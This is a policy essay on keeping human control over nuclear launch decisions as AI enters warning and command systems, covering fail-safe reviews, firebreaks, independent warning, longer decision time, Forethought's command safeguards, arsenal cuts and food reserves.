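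After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch is plainly a major military operation, so the understanding should cover it. It adds little to the 2024 promise except reassurance that a new US president has not dropped the idea. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

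Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states might find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear issues. That is plausible, since no government wants software to start a nuclear war and promising to prevent it does not require giving up any warheads. But compliance would be harder to check than the number of missile silos, which inspectors can count, because no government will let a rival examine the software in its warning centre.

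### How a human can be in the loop and still add no check

Suppose one program merges radar and satellite data and reports a 95% chance of an attack. Another summarises the enemy's recent movements for the officers on the emergency conference, and a third drafts a list of responses. The president listens for six minutes, picks a response and reads out his codes. A human has made the decision, so the United States has kept its 2024 promise. But everything the president knew about the attack came from software, and he had no way to tell whether it was wrong.

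Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, warned in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that AI could change what commanders believe to be true and speed up their decisions without ever having authority to launch. He thinks this may be the greatest danger. He distinguishes NC2, the president's authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, which includes the hardware and software needed to use that authority. A promise that a human will give the launch order protects the authority, but AI in the hardware and software can still affect the order.

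In March 2026 the head of the American nuclear command described AI as "integral" to its mission because it helps staff interpret vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say that AI judges whether an attack is under way.

Presidents have depended on machines since the first warning radars, but an AI model's judgement may be harder to check than a radar warning. In 1980 officers could telephone the radar sites, look at the numbers and see that they made no sense. A large AI model's output may include no reason that a human can check in ten minutes, and automation bias makes people less likely to try. Human control is therefore much stronger if someone in the chain of command can examine the evidence without relying on the software that made the judgement.

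### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of everything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. The former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick led one for the United States between 1990 and 1992. The country later added coded locks to its submarine missiles, which crews had been physically able to fire without a code from shore.

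AI makes fail-safe reviews harder. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams points out that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement is central. All three assumptions may fail for AI. She adds that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

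A review would therefore need experts from both fields and a list of every place where AI affects what nuclear commanders see. The list would include intelligence from conventional headquarters, where the false report about the Chinese ship began. Reviewers could then feed invented attacks and faulty data into a copy of the system and record who noticed the error, how long it took and which evidence revealed it. They could repeat the tests after each major software update.

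Each government could do this alone and keep the results secret, so the proposal needs no treaty and reveals nothing to an enemy. But a government could ignore what it found. In 1979 NORAD knew it needed a separate computer for testing but could not get the money.

### Binding promises, firebreaks and independent warning

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he makes four proposals:

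- The major nuclear-armed states should formally commit themselves to effective human control over any use of nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement.
- Their experts should discuss automated "firebreaks" that stop AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.
- They should move away from plans for prompt retaliation.
- They should agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

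A firebreak in software that picks targets in a conventional war could, for example, block any strike near a known nuclear base or warning radar until a senior officer had reviewed it. This would help prevent inadvertent escalation, but it would fail if the list of nuclear sites were out of date. A firebreak in the warning system might prevent software acting on its own from raising any force's alert level.

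Independent sources of warning guard more directly against a mistaken launch. American practice already requires warning from two kinds of sensor, but both could feed the same AI. To keep the sources independent, the military could have separate teams build the radar and satellite software, train the two programs on different data, and block each from receiving the other's output. It could also keep one route from sensor to president that uses no AI. If the software reported an attack and that route showed none, officers would have a reason to doubt the software.

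Another government can also be an independent source. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warnings of missile launches, but they never opened it. In a case like the Norwegian rocket, a Russian officer there could have asked an American officer what the American satellites had detected. Few leaders would trust an enemy's word during a real attack, but a shared record from calm years would at least make a false reply harder to invent.

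### Longer decision time

How long leaders have to decide whether to launch depends mostly on policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, they might have only minutes if they planned to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that diplomats and campaigners are raising concerns about AI before the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

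A president could gain time by deciding in advance to wait until warheads had exploded before launching. If an alarm of a Russian missile attack were false, the president would know after about half an hour, when nothing landed. Faster software might save a minute or two in assessing the alarm, far less than waiting would gain.

Governments could also make a quick launch physically impossible, for instance by storing warheads apart from their missiles, as China does with most of its arsenal. This would be more reliable than a policy of waiting, because a frightened leader could abandon a policy in seconds. In a crisis, however, both sides might race to put the warheads back, and each could see the other's work as preparation for an attack. Keeping submarines at sea reduces this danger because neither side would need to finish first.

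### Forethought's three safeguards

In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats nuclear command as a model for military AI. Torges argues that today's armies are hard to turn against their own country because thousands of officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order. If obedient machines replaced them, one hacker, plotter or faulty AI at the top could control the whole force. Nuclear states have long faced a similar problem because a handful of people control enormous destructive power. Torges groups their solutions into three safeguards.

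**Integrity of command** means ensuring that forces act only on genuine orders, for example by checking codes. **Containment** means limiting how much of the force any one person or system can reach, so that a single failure does less damage. **Soundness of command** means checking the orders themselves, either by requiring more than one person at the top to agree or by letting people below refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

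| Safeguard | Unauthorised launch | Mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Blocks orders from hackers and from officers without authority | No effect, because the order is genuine |
| Containment | Limits how many weapons a rogue crew or hacked system could fire | Little effect, because the president can order the whole force to launch |
| Soundness of command | Helps if crews can recognise and refuse an improper order | Could stop it, if a second decision-maker has separate information |

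Containment also helps against an accidental launch, since a fault in one missile should not fire the others. But only soundness of command addresses the kind of error that nearly reached the American president in 1980. Torges observes that leaders readily accept integrity and containment because both protect their control, while soundness restricts them and usually needs their consent. That may be why the United States has elaborate codes and crew votes but lets the president alone order a launch.

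The fault tree for false alarms gives a rough idea of what a second decision-maker might achieve. In its calm version, leaders launch on one in three of the false alarms that reach them, for a yearly risk of about 0.88%. If two people had to agree and each judged the evidence independently, the chance would fall to

1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9,

and the yearly risk to about 0.29%. If both heard the same briefing and the second followed the first, the risk would barely change. A right to refuse illegal orders would do even less, because firing back at what looked like a large attack would probably seem lawful to the crews.

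Critics of requiring a second vote argue that an enemy could stop the country from launching by killing one of the two people. To guard against this, a government could name deputies, or require the second vote only if no nuclear weapon has exploded yet. Waiting for a second vote would also make it harder to launch on warning, which people who want to keep that option would see as a drawback and its critics as a benefit.

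Torges's safeguards apply to orders, but a mistaken launch begins with false evidence of an attack. Codes could prove that a warning came from a real satellite, which would help if a hacker faked missile tracks. They would not have helped in 1983, when sunlight caused a real satellite to send a false missile warning.

### Measures that work whatever starts the war

Human control can prevent only wars that nobody decided to start. Suppose half of all future nuclear wars would begin that way. Perfect launch safeguards would then halve the number of wars but leave the effects of the other half unchanged. Fewer warheads, different targets and food reserves would reduce the harm from every war. Making wars smaller could also reduce the risk of extinction by a much larger proportion than it reduces their size. Suppose the largest likely war would produce 150 Tg of soot, and humanity could survive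 80 Tg but not 150. Halving the soot to 75 Tg would then remove almost all the risk of extinction from soot.

The by-product view gives a reason to cut the number of warheads. Limits are also necessary under the intent view, because its claim that no attack could kill everyone holds only for arsenals of roughly the present size. In the famine study by Xia and her colleagues, 4,400 explosions over cities produce 150 Tg of soot. If Russia and the United States halved their combined stockpile of about 8,100 warheads, they would have about 4,050, too few to produce that much soot even if every one hit a city.

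One objection to a smaller American force is that it might fail to deter Russia and China at the same time. Perry World House names concern about China's build-up as one reason the limits on American and Russian warheads lapsed. France, too, announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal. Kimball replies that every nuclear-armed state already has more than enough weapons to meet its own requirements for deterrence. He is right if deterrence means being able to destroy an attacker's main cities and bases after a first strike, which a few hundred surviving warheads could do, but not if it means being able to destroy every enemy missile. However, a force built to destroy every enemy missile also gives the enemy a reason to launch early. Governments should cut missiles in vulnerable silos before submarines, so that the smaller force is not easier to destroy.

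The case for aiming nuclear weapons away from cities rests mainly on the by-product view, because doing so could prevent most of the soot. On the intent view it would do little, since someone who wanted to kill everyone would choose different targets. Many strategists think the threat to an enemy's cities is what deters a ruthless leader, and they fear that sparing cities would make war look bearable. But crews could still retarget the weapons, so no enemy could count on its cities surviving. For the same reason, a promise to spare cities would be hard to verify and easy to reverse. The policy would help most in a mistaken launch, when the president would probably use the plans already prepared.

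**Ending launch on warning** would reduce the chance of a war but not limit its effects, so as protection against extinction it has the least support on the intent view and the most on the by-product view. On the indirect view, it also helps because a large war that is avoided cannot weaken the survivors. Defenders of launch on warning say that an enemy might attack first if it thought it could destroy the missiles in their silos. This argument is weak for the United States, because those missiles carry about 400 of its 1,770 deployed warheads, or 23%, and submarines carry more than half. Russia would give up more, because land-based missiles carry about half of its deployed warheads and it keeps fewer submarines at sea. The United States could stop planning to launch on warning without waiting for Russia, but Russia might first want limits on American missile defences and accurate missiles.

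**Food reserves.** The indirect view gives the best argument for these, since well-fed survivors would be more likely to keep order, farm and recover. They would also save many lives if the by-product view is right about soot. The world keeps roughly 900 million tonnes of cereals in stock. At 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, feeding eight billion people 1,911 kilocalories a day for a year would take

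8 billion × 1,911 × 365 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 1.6 trillion kg,

or 1.6 billion tonnes. Present stocks would therefore last nearly seven months if people ate nothing else and shared everything. After a war that produced 5 Tg of soot, the same stocks could go much further. A 7% loss from a yearly cereal harvest of about 3 billion tonnes is 210 million tonnes, which the stocks could cover for about four years. After 150 Tg, they would mostly buy time to move people, plant hardier crops and start producing emergency foods.

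Buying another 700 million tonnes at $250 a tonne would cost about $175 billion, not counting storage, and buying it quickly would raise prices for the poor. Governments could build the reserve up slowly in years of good harvests. They would also need to store it in many places, because a store beside a major port might burn on the first day, and supplies held in a single country might never reach the others.

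Cold War critics of civil defence feared that preparing to survive a nuclear war would make leaders more willing to fight one. That worry is reasonable for shelters that protect a government and its soldiers. There is much less reason to worry about grain reserves in Kenya or Indonesia, which would save people who have no say in whether a nuclear war begins and would not protect the leaders who could start one.
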